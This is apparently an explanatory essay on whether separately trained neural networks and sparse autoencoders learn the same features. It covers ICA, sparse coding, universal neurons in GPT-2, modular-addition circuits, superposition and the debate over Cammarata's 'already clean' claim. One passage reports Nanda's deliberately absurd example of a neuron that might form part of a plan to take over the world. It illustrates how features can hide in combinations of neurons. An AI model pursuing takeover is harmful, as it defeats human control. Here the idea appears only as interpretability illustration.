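| 45° | 1.41 | 1.27 |
| 90° | 1.00 | 1.27 |

The first kind of data has a single description with the lowest sparsity penalty, apart from the order and signs of the axes, which are all that a 90° turn changes. For the second kind, the average penalty is 4/π ≈ 1.27 at every angle, so a preference for sparse descriptions doesn't help. The data determine a single set of features only if the learner prefers some descriptions to others and the data are structured so that one description fits that preference best.

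### Separating mixed signals

Suppose four microphones record four people talking at once, so each recording is a different weighted sum of the four voices. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for recovering the voices from the recordings alone. It looks for weighted sums of the recordings that are statistically independent, meaning that the value of one gives no information about the others.

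Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that the recordings don't determine the weights if all the sources follow bell curves. Such data contain no information beyond their variances and correlations. For four recordings, these amount to 10 numbers, but there are 16 unknown weights. Once standardised, the data form a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, like the points on the circle.

Distributions other than the bell curve contain more information. A sum of independent signals tends to be closer to a bell curve than the signals themselves, so the original sources are the combinations of the recordings that look least like one. In the 1950s Darmois and Skitovich proved the basic result that, if there are as many recordings as sources and at most one source follows a bell curve, independence determines the sources except for their order, sign and scale.

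However, independence and sparsity can favour different axes. Suppose two independent sources each take the value 1 or −1 at random, so the data are the four corners of a square. On the original axes, the absolute values of each corner's coordinates add up to 2. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, every corner lies on an axis and the sum falls to about 1.41. The new coordinates aren't independent, because one is zero exactly when the other isn't. A learner that favours sparse descriptions by minimising this sum will choose the turned axes, even though the data came from the original ones.

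*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two properties. A method has statistical identifiability if it gives the same representation in every run, and structural identifiability if that representation matches whatever generated the data. The sparse learner has the first but not the second. So if separately trained networks agree on their features, those features may reflect real divisions in the world, or they may just reflect biases the networks share.

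### Size and position in a picture

An image's pixels depend on factors such as an object's size and position, but they are not weighted sums of those factors. Researchers call recovering such factors disentanglement. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that disentanglement is impossible from images alone without assumptions about both the learner and the data. For any set of independent factors, infinitely many other sets of independent factors could have produced exactly the same images while thoroughly mixing the original ones.

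Rotating the axes can produce a different set of independent factors that describes the same data. Suppose that an object's size and position are independent and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. We can convert each value to the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left, rotate the axes by 45 degrees, and convert the results back to proportions. An object with size 0.84 and position 0.5 then has the values 0.76 and 0.24. The new factors are also independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1, and they contain all the information needed to draw the picture, but making the object bigger changes both of them.

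Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 networks, using six methods designed to encourage disentanglement and seven image datasets with known true factors. They ran each combination of method, strength and dataset with 50 random seeds, which fix choices such as the starting weights. The choice of method explained 37% of the variation in how well the networks separated the factors. The method and the strength at which it was applied together explained 59%, and the rest came from the seed. The researchers found no reliable way to identify the good runs without knowing the true factors.

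They conclude that disentanglement needs the right biases, not that it is hopeless. Empiricists and rationalists can both accept this, because the bias could be as general as a preference for sparsity or as specialised as an expectation about objects.

Data recorded over time can supply some of the missing information. In a video, each factor has to be independent of the others' past and future values as well as their current ones, which rules out many false solutions. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that, under suitable conditions, this is enough to recover the factors, apart from their order and some rescaling of each one. A baby watching a room gets this kind of data, whereas the networks in the disentanglement study were given separate pictures.

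### Edges in natural images

The basic ICA result doesn't apply when there are more features than measurements. Many researchers think networks store more features than they have neurons by letting the features' directions overlap, which is called the superposition hypothesis. There are then infinitely many ways to write any point as a weighted sum of these directions. Sparse coding narrows the choice by describing each point with only a few directions from a large dictionary.

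In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field had a program learn a dictionary for small patches of natural photographs, with a penalty for using many entries at once. Without any built-in information about edges, the program learned small striped patterns, each at its own position and angle, that pick out edges and bars. Many cells in the primary visual cortex respond to similar patterns. A general preference for sparse descriptions can therefore produce features that might seem to require building in. The result doesn't show whether brains learn these features or evolution supplied them because they are efficient.

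Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, worked out conditions under which only one dictionary fits the data. In the simplest case, each data point uses a single entry, so the data lie on separate lines through the origin, one for each entry. Any other dictionary of the same size that describes each point with one entry must also have an entry on every line, so it can differ only in the order, sign and length of its entries.

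When points use several entries, the proof needs two conditions:

- **No ambiguous codes.** Two different sparse descriptions must never give the same point. A dictionary with a horizontal, a vertical and a diagonal direction breaks this rule if points can use two entries, because (1, 1) is one step across and one step up, but also 1.41 steps along the diagonal.
- **Enough variety.** The data must include enough examples of every combination of entries. If each point uses *k* of *m* entries, *k* + 1 random examples of each combination will do. For two entries out of 10, that is 3 × 45 = 135 examples.

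The number of examples the theorem requires grows extremely fast. For a dictionary with 16,384 entries, of which each data point uses 64, it is about 10¹⁸². Fewer may be enough, but no real data set could contain every combination of entries, so this theorem can't guarantee that a dictionary of this size is unique.

Sparse coding can work better than the guarantee requires. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which a program received only random mixtures of an image's pixels, half as many mixtures as pixels. The dictionary it learned looked like noise, but the edge-like features reappeared when researchers checked which patterns in the original images went with each entry. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends the uniqueness result to noisy data, which determine the dictionary up to a small error.

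### A word for "sidewalktree"

In practice nobody knows how many entries the right dictionary has. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove a uniqueness result that compares dictionaries of different sizes. They assume that each data point is a sparse combination of basic features, called atoms, and that the data are rich enough to cover every such combination. Any smaller dictionary that describes the data exactly must then use at least twice as many entries for at least one point.

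They illustrate the pressure towards atoms with the example of someone who looks out of the window every day and sees a tree by a sidewalk. She could save a word by inventing "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, she would need to add a second word, "nosidewalk". She would then have as many words as if she had started with "tree" and "sidewalk", and would use two words instead of one to describe a tree on its own.

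They show that, under suitable conditions, a dictionary too small to hold every atom will contain approximately the most common ones, and that larger dictionaries will add rarer ones. But if two atoms always occur together, the data cannot separate them. In the Martian cell experiment, for example, the students who first saw two blobs only as a joined pair seem to have learned the pair as one feature.

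Peng and colleagues suggest that similar pressures may help explain why nearly all languages have words for things like knees, rivers and drinking. This explanation works only if the world consists of sparse combinations of shared parts, as the theorem assumes.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite another network's activations using a few directions from a dictionary. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that even if two runs learn the same dictionary, they may use different entries to describe the same input. Nelson et al. get close to uniqueness by requiring accurate reconstruction, dense sampling, varied combinations of features, and directions that are distinct enough when they occur together. The directions need to be distinct only in combinations that actually occur, which is far easier to check than every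 possible combination.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that separate runs will converge on the same features if the training objective has a single best solution and training finds it. More data can't make up for an objective with several equally good solutions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, built artificial data in which some of the true features lay in a low-dimensional space. Different runs recovered the space but not the individual features within it. This may help explain why real sparse autoencoders don't learn exactly the same features in every run.

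### Natural latents

We can ask whether some variable must be recoverable from every good description, rather than whether there is a unique description. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each learner's variable must account for everything that links the two parts. Alice wants to be sure she can work out her variable from Bob's, whatever his is.

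She can guarantee this only if her variable, which they call a natural latent, meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once we know the variable, learning about one part tells us nothing more about the other.
- **Redundancy.** We can work out the variable from either part alone.

The temperature of a gas in a sealed container is a good example. A thermometer at either end gives nearly the same reading, so temperature is redundant. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about the detailed motions of the molecules at one end from those at the other.

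This holds because Bob's variable accounts for everything that links the two parts, so it must contain any information available from both. Alice's variable is redundant, which means it consists of such information and can be worked out from Bob's. No weaker condition on Alice's variable would be enough, because Bob might use a complete description of the first part, which would also account for everything that links the two. Alice could then translate from Bob only if her variable could be worked out from the first part alone. Bob might equally use a complete description of the second part, so her variable must also be available from that part alone.

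Real variables usually meet these conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider someone who initially thinks every bias of a coin is equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with the same coin. The two results will almost always match unless the coin is very nearly fair, so knowing the second result leaves, on average, only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often.

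If Alice and Bob both have natural latents for the same two parts, each can translate the other's variable into their own. This makes natural latents a plausible explanation of why different minds might share some concepts. Wentworth and Lorell suggest, but don't prove, that learners with limited capacity will tend to use them, and many pairs of things have no interesting natural latent. The guarantee also covers only the information in the variables, so their formats can differ. For example, Alice might describe a loaded die by the chance of each face while Bob uses several mixtures of those chances, and they could translate perfectly even if their descriptions had no numbers in common.

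### What equal predictions fix in a network

For many trained networks, equal predictions leave less room than this for the features to differ. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) studies a family of networks that includes image classifiers and language models such as GPT-2. These networks turn each input into a vector and have another vector for every possible output. Multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the results gives the output's score, called a logit, and the network converts the logits into probabilities.

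Suppose a network gives the tomato the vector (3, 4) and the output "red" the vector (0.6, 0.8), so "red" gets a logit of 5. Another network could double the first entry of every input vector and halve the first entry of every output vector. Its vectors for the tomato and "red" would be (6, 4) and (0.3, 0.8), which also give a logit of 5, and its predictions would match the first network's for every input and output.

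Roeder and colleagues proved that if two networks make identical predictions, their vectors for each input can differ only by a linear change, which can include rotating the axes as well as stretching them. The ratio between two outputs' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so every such difference must be the same in both networks. Each difference is a weighted sum of the entries in the input's vector. If the vector has *M* entries, *M* suitably varied differences give enough equations to calculate one network's vector from the other's, with the same linear map for every input. This requires at least *M* + 1 possible outputs, and language models usually have far more.

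If one network has a direction for redness in this layer, the other must have one too. But every other direction in the first network also has a counterpart in the second, so the theorem doesn't determine which directions are features. A further limitation is that the linear identifiability theorem discussed in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) assumes as many features as dimensions, which excludes networks that use superposition.

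Real networks only come close to making the same predictions. Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 and found that, after allowing for linear changes, the models' vectors were more similar to each other in the last layer, where the theorem applies, than in earlier layers. But *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) describes two networks whose predictions are very close by a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but whose vectors are very different. This measure gives little weight to unlikely outputs. If one network gives a word a probability of one in a million and another one in a billion, the divergence is hardly affected, although the logits may differ by about 7. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) shows that close logits are a better guarantee of similar vectors.

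Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to earlier layers in their paper on statistical and structural identifiability. If two networks produce the same outputs and their later layers don't stretch or squeeze distances much, their earlier representations must be nearly the same up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift. ICA can then remove some of the remaining freedom. For two independently trained Pythia language models, it achieved 25% of the improvement that came from fitting the best rotation directly. For networks trained to fill in hidden parts of images, it achieved nearly 60%.

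### Why a neuron's axis can be special

These theorems treat a layer as a space in which any set of axes is equally valid. If a layer passed its activations directly to the next layer's weights, we could rotate its axes, adjust those weights to match, and leave the network's behaviour unchanged. But most layers also apply a simple function to each neuron separately. A common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

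With ReLU, we can no longer turn the axes freely. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). On axes turned by 45 degrees, the same starting point has coordinates 0 and −1.41, and ReLU turns both into zero. No change to the next layer can recover the lost 1. We can still swap two neurons along with their connections, as Roeder and colleagues point out, or multiply a neuron's activation by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number.

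A network can also benefit from giving a feature its own neuron. Suppose weak signs of redness are usually false alarms. If one neuron represents only redness, the network can subtract a fixed amount from that neuron's total input, and ReLU will remove the weak signals without affecting any other feature. If redness and smallness are spread across the same two neurons, cutting off low values in either neuron will distort both features.

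This encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. With three features and two neurons, at least one feature can't have a neuron to itself. The tendency is also weaker in some parts of a network. In transformers, the networks behind current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The layers mostly use weighted sums to read from this total and write to it, so there is much less reason to expect its individual coordinates to stand for anything.

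## Do separately trained networks develop the same neurons and circuits?

Functions like ReLU act on each neuron separately, so it is reasonable to compare networks neuron by neuron. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and their colleagues trained the same image-recognition network several times on the same photographs, each time from different random starting weights. They then looked for neurons in different networks whose activations rose and fell together from image to image.

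Li and colleagues found close matches in the other networks for some neurons but not all. Small groups of neurons in two networks often spanned the same space, although the individual neurons pointed in different directions within it. The networks could represent the same range of properties but divided that range differently among their neurons.

### Curve detectors

In *Zoom In* (2020), Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and their colleagues speculated that a network's features stand for properties people can understand, and that weights connect these features into circuits, small groups whose joint computation people can follow. They also speculated that the same features and circuits form in different networks, which they called universality.

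Their best example was the curve detector, a neuron that responds to a curved edge at a particular angle. InceptionV1, an image network that Google released in 2014, has a family of these neurons, each for a different angle. A curve detector has positive weights from earlier neurons that detect short lines and slight curves along the curve it detects, and negative weights from neurons that detect edges bending the other way. This circuit is simple enough that the researchers later set the weights by hand and got working curve detectors.

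In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata and colleagues report finding curve-detecting neurons in every vision model they had explored in detail. This is good evidence that these neurons recur across models, but the team had explored only a few models that closely. We would also expect curve detectors to recur, because Olshausen and Field's program learned edges from photographs using just a preference for sparse descriptions, and a curve is slightly more complex than an edge. A better test of universality would cover all the neurons in a network, including those nobody chose as examples.

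### Counting universal neurons

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, made such a count. They used five copies of the language model GPT-2 medium, trained on the same data from different seeds. They chose these conditions to be as favourable to universality as possible, because changing the seed is about the smallest change one can make. Their matching rule works as follows:

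1. Run all five networks on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and record every neuron's activations.
2. Take a neuron in the first network and find the neuron in the second whose activations correlate with it most strongly.
3. Find its strongest correlation again after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer of the second network, which roughly rotates the layer's axes.
4. Subtract the second correlation from the first, and average the result over the other four networks.

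Gurnee and colleagues call the result the excess correlation, and they count a neuron as universal if its excess is above 0.5. The third step is needed because a rotated layer contains the same information but no longer has the original neurons. Suppose a neuron's best matches have an average correlation of 0.8. If it correlates at only 0.2 with the rotated layers, its excess is 0.6 and it counts as universal. If it correlates at 0.4 with them, its excess is only 0.4 and the neuron doesn't count as universal, because much of the match would have appeared whichever axes the other networks used.

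In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3%, counted as universal. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M, another language model, but 4.16% in GPT-2 small. Since GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, about 1,530 of them are universal, more than in GPT-2 medium. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow. But Pythia-160M is much closer in size to GPT-2 small than to GPT-2 medium, so size can't be the whole explanation.

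The neurons that passed are usually easy to interpret. The most common kind responds to one particular word or part of a word. Others respond to a letter of the alphabet, and 18 of the 26 letters have universal neurons of this kind. Still others respond when the previous token contains a comma, when the text is medical, or when it mentions places in Canada. These neurons are inactive most of the time, as we would expect if each responds to one specific thing.

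Some universal neurons are easier to understand by their effects. One raises the probability that the next token is a number between 1700 and 2050, which usually means a year. Many neurons in later layers instead lower the probability of a group of similar tokens. One unusual neuron in the last layer hardly changes which tokens the model favours but makes the model less confident in its prediction, and another makes it more confident.

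Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five copies of GPT-2 small through training. Their results show how much the count depends on where one sets the threshold:

| Training steps | Universal if excess is above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

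These numbers are a little higher than Gurnee's, perhaps because Nandan and colleagues required a neuron to match one other network at a time, while Gurnee averaged the match across four. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Most of the agreement therefore appears in the first quarter of training, and later training adds only a little.

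Nandan and colleagues also set the outputs of the universal neurons to zero, which changed the model's predictions a great deal. They report that zeroing all the other neurons changed the predictions very little. That would mean a language model can do without about 94% of its neurons, which is so surprising that I would want to see someone replicate it.

The matching rule requires one neuron in each network to do the same job, so neither study shows that networks have only a few percent of their features in common. Two networks could share many features without meeting this requirement, as we can see in a task where mathematicians can list every feature a network might use.

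### Adding round a circle

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and their colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, so that 112 + 3 = 2. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol and had to learn from examples how the numbers relate.

It learned to place the numbers on circles. On a circle with frequency *k*, adding one moves you *k*/113 of the way round. To add *a* and *b*, the network combines their angles and gives each possible answer *c* a score that depends on how well its angle fits:

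cos(360° × *k* × (*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113)

The score is 1 if *c* is right and lower otherwise. There are 56 different frequencies, because moving *k*/113 of the way round in one direction gives the same circle as moving (113 − *k*)/113 in the other. The network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

One frequency would be enough in principle, but some wrong answers would score almost as well as the right one. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, and the right answer scores 1. At the other four frequencies, the wrong answer scores −0.990, 0.819, 0.986 and −0.418. If the network gives all five frequencies equal weight, the wrong answer totals about 1.4 and the right answer totals 5.

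The task doesn't favour these five frequencies over others. Because 113 is prime, multiplying every number by 14 (wrapping round at 113) gives new labels that add up in exactly the same way as the old ones. This relabelling turns frequency 1 into frequency 14. The two labellings are equivalent before training, so the frequencies the network learns depend on its random starting weights and on which sums are in its training data.

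Suppose two networks each learn five frequencies, drawn at random from the same list of 56. There are about 3.8 million possible sets, and the two networks will share no frequency about 61% of the time. Neurons tuned to different frequencies have a correlation of zero across all possible sums, so in those cases Gurnee's rule would find no match, even though both networks get every answer right and draw their features from the same list.

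Roeder's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies to networks that agree on the probability of every output. These two agree only on which answer is best, and they rank the wrong answers differently.

Bilal Chughtai, Chan and Nanda extended this work in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023). They trained networks on other groups, which are sets of operations where doing one after another always gives an operation in the set. One example is the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Each group has a fixed list of irreducible representations, which are basic ways to represent its members as grids of numbers. The list for five objects has seven entries, but one represents every rearrangement identically, so it can't help with the task.

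Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the networks' features came from this list, but that different runs learned different entries and in a different order. They called this weak universality, as opposed to strong universality, in which every network would learn the same features. The distinction is useful for studying shared primitives because two learners with different features may still have learned them from a common set determined by the structure of the problem.

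Even with the features listed, researchers disagreed about how the networks use them. Dashiell Stander and his colleagues studied the same task and concluded that the networks use a different algorithm, which relies on how the rearrangements divide into subgroups. In 2024 Wilson Wu and his colleagues found further structure in such networks and used it to partly reconcile the two explanations.

### The clock and the pizza

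Networks may also combine the same features in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and their colleagues compared two ways to do modular addition. Both put the numbers on circles. A network that uses the Clock algorithm adds the angles, which requires it to multiply the two points' coordinates together:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

A network that uses the Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points, which requires only addition. On an ordinary clock face with a radius of 1, here are some pairs of hours that add up to 4:

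| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---:|
| 1 and 3 | Towards 2 | 0.87 |
| 12 and 4 | Towards 2 | 0.50 |
| 6 and 10 | Towards 8 | 0.50 |
| 5 and 11 | None | 0 |

The midpoints all lie on the line between 2 and 8, so the network can learn that a midpoint on this line means the sum is 4. Each possible sum has its own line through the centre, and the lines divide the circle like the cuts in a pizza. This method's weakness is that opposite numbers have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines meet. A network can reduce this problem by using several frequencies, each with its own circle, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

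Zhong and colleagues found that small changes to a network's design or starting weights could determine whether it learned the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, and that some networks used both at once. A network whose first step could only add its inputs tended to learn Pizza, while one with ordinary attention, which allows a kind of multiplication, tended to learn Clock.

Whether Clock and Pizza are really two algorithms depends on how much detail we consider. In 2025 Gavin McCracken and his colleagues argued that both are versions of one more abstract procedure, in which each frequency narrows down the possible answers and the network combines the results. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish between networks that give the same outputs, follow the same steps, contain the same information, or have individual parts that do the same job. On Zhong's account, only the outputs are clearly the same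 in the Clock and Pizza networks.

Language is less symmetrical than modular addition. Recognising "the" helps a language model more than recognising "zebra", so different networks are under more pressure to learn the same features. We should therefore expect random seeds to matter less in language models than in these small networks, but we can't say how much less without measuring it.

### Five features in two neurons

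The count in GPT-2 may also be low because neurons are the wrong things to match. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, neuroscientists were already discussing such cells in the 1960s. The standard example in an artificial network is an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. If each network grouped unrelated features at random, hardly any neuron would have a counterpart in another network, even one with exactly the same features.

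In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how training can produce such neurons. They trained very small networks to store and then recover more features than the networks had neurons. If the features were rarely present, a network could store five of them in two neurons by arranging their directions 72 degrees apart, like the points of a regular pentagon.

When A is present on its own, the direction for A gives a reading of 1. Its neighbours B and E each give a false reading of cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and C and D give negative readings. The network can subtract 0.31 from every reading and apply ReLU, which removes all the false ones. This is what it recovers in three cases:

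| Features present | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows are good enough to use, but in the third row the network's output omits both features that are present and includes one that isn't. This arrangement helps only if A and C rarely occur together. If they often do, the network performs better if it stores fewer features and keeps them separate.

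Each of the two neurons helps store most of the five features, so both are polysemantic. But neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. If a network with two neurons stores redness along (0.6, 0.8) and smallness along (0.8, −0.6), both neurons respond to both properties, even though there are only two features and their directions are perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that it was unclear how far their results apply to full-sized networks.

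Some evidence suggests that real networks have features without a neuron of their own. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that individual neurons don't reveal, and found more curve detectors at angles the known neurons don't cover. So even curve detectors, the best example of universal neurons, include some features that are not individual neurons.

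### Is the cat and car neuron a mixture?

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence for superposition, and that most neurons are understandable as they are. The essay started a public argument among interpretability researchers.

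Cammarata began with the cat and car neuron. In passages quoted by the blogger thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata recalls looking again at pictures he had seen hundreds of times and asking what they had in common. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, found in both the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle. He also reports more than a hundred other neurons in InceptionV1 that each respond to one pose or outline in several kinds of object.

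The V-shape reading makes predictions that "cats and cars" doesn't. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that V-shaped flames activate it and rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. These are good reasons to think the mixture was less arbitrary than it looked. Still, Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron does detect cats and cars, with the V shape as their shared feature.

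Cammarata proposes that neurons whose inputs have no single property in common develop through what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one job, takes on related ones, and then takes on others related to those. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In his account, features share a neuron because they are alike in some way that helps with the task, rather than because they rarely occur together, as in the superposition account.

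A neuron has two poles, the positive and negative sides of its activation. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba, he judged that about 90% of poles have one main function, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related functions, and he could not yet explain 2–4%.

The figure is higher for poles than it would be for whole neurons. If a neuron's two poles are independent, 81% of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) have one main job at each pole. Many of those neurons would still have two jobs in total, because the jobs at the positive and negative poles need not be related.

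The new estimates are also hard to compare with older ones. In 2023 a team that included Cammarata had GPT-4 describe every neuron in GPT-2 XL. A program then predicted each neuron's activations from its description, and the team scored the predictions against the real activations. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, about 0.3%, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. The share was 1.7% by the team's most generous measure.

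Cammarata has now re-examined the same model and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The margin of error for a sample of that size is about four percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference. But he had better tools this time and asked a different question. A neuron can have one main meaning even if a short description predicts its activations badly. Thezvi points out that the 1.7% figure can't be compared directly with the higher estimate for Qwen3-32B.

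### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with a single meaning is too loose and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic.

The neuron for "iy" shows why the definition matters. Its inputs form a chain in which each resembles the one before, but the first and last have little in common. A long enough chain can connect almost any two things, so a generous judge could find one main job in nearly every neuron. The V shape is more convincing because it excludes some inputs. A fair test would be to describe each neuron from half of its inputs, then see how well other people can use the description to pick out the rest.

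Nanda also worries about what a description of a neuron leaves out. In an example reported by the Hindustan Times, he describes a neuron that responds to pointed objects but might also, when active together with a neuron for socks, be part of a plan to take over the world. Like the pentagon, this deliberately absurd example illustrates that a feature can exist in a combination of neurons, and someone who examines them one at a time will miss it. Even if Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, their weaker activations could store other features. His estimate is evidence against neurons being arbitrary mixtures, but it doesn't rule out superposition.

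Head Topics reports the objection that understanding neurons is not enough, because we must also explain how they work together in circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's neurons are as sparse a set of features as a sparse autoencoder provides, and used them to trace which parts of the model produce a given behaviour. Many researchers had turned to sparse autoencoders because they expected circuits made of neurons to be tangled. This result makes neurons a more practical place to start, but it doesn't require each neuron to have one meaning, since a small group of polysemantic neurons could also carry out a task.

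### A clear job without a counterpart

Cammarata's 70% and Gurnee's 1–5% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. The first is the share of neurons whose function a person can identify, and the second is the share that have a counterpart in another network. In the networks trained on modular addition, for example, a researcher can say exactly which frequency a neuron is tuned to, yet a network trained from another seed may have no neuron for that frequency.

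Gurnee and colleagues found that neurons that recur across networks are usually easy to interpret, but it doesn't follow that most easily interpreted neurons recur. If Cammarata's estimate for GPT-2 XL is roughly right, and the smaller GPT-2 models are similar, most neurons with one main function have no close counterpart in a network trained from another seed.

Networks could end up this way just by dividing the same material more or less finely. Suppose one network has a separate neuron for place names in each of four regions, including Canada, while another has a single neuron for all four. Each region's place names make up 1% of tokens, and each neuron is either on or off. The first network's Canada neuron then has a correlation of only 0.49 with the second network's four-region neuron, so it fails Gurnee's test even before we subtract anything for the rotated layers. Every neuron here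 is easy to understand, and both networks recognise the same places, though the second needs other neurons to tell the regions apart.

People can differ in the same way. The students who learned the Martian cells in different orders could all sort them correctly, but some apparently had one feature where others had two. If networks differ mainly in how finely they divide things, allowing several neurons in one network to match one in another, or comparing directions instead of neurons, should reveal more agreement. Neither method will help if the networks differ as the modular addition networks do, because one network has features that the other never learned.

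## Do sparse autoencoders find the same features in every run?

To compare directions instead of neurons, researchers usually find the directions with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which describes a layer's activations using a few entries from a learned dictionary. An SAE also starts from random weights, so it may find different directions in each training run. In the experiments described here, researchers train two SAEs from different seeds on the activations of the same network, so differences between the dictionaries can't come from the network having learned different features.

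### How a sparse autoencoder works

Two equations describe an SAE:

```
z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)
ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec
```

The vector *h* contains the layer's activations. Each unit of the SAE, called a latent, has its own row of weights in the encoder, W_enc. To score a latent, the encoder multiplies each entry of *h* by the matching weight in the latent's row, adds up the products, and adds the latent's entry in b_enc. The sparsity rule σ sets most of the scores to zero, and the rest are the latents' activations, *z*. Each latent also has a direction, which is a column of the decoder, W_dec. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation, adds up the results, and adds a fixed vector, b_dec. The total, *ĥ*, should be close to *h*.

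One sparsity rule combines ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero, with a penalty on activity. Training then minimises this loss:

|*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ × (the sum of the latents' activations)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on activity. Suppose a tomato produces the activations (3, 4), and the dictionary contains the redness direction (0.6, 0.8). A feature activation of 5 would reconstruct the tomato's activations exactly. But if λ is 1, a feature activation of *a* gives a loss of (5 − *a*)² + *a*, which is lowest when *a* is 4.5, so the penalty makes the reconstruction slightly understate the tomato's redness.

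The TopK rule avoids this by keeping only the *k* highest scores for each input and setting the rest to zero. It needs no penalty, so it doesn't shrink the activations that remain. A typical SAE for GPT-2 describes vectors of 768 numbers using 16,384 latents, of which 64 are active at a time.

### Matching two dictionaries

The order of the latents is arbitrary, so latent 12 in one SAE might correspond to latent 9,000 in another. Researchers look for corresponding latents by comparing their directions. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. A common rule is that two latents match if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. This threshold is far above chance in 768 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero. Even the closest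 of 16,384 random directions to a given latent's direction would usually have a cosine similarity of only about 0.15.

It also matters whether two latents can share a partner. Suppose the first SAE has latents A1 and A2, the second has B1 and B2, and their cosines are as follows:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If we match each latent to its best counterpart, A1 and A2 are both matched with B1, and both pass the threshold. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. It pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.4 rather than the 1.0 of the other possible pairing, and only A2 passes. In practice the two methods usually agree. When Gerasimov and colleagues replaced best matches with one-to-one pairs, the set of latents that counted as matched hardly changed.

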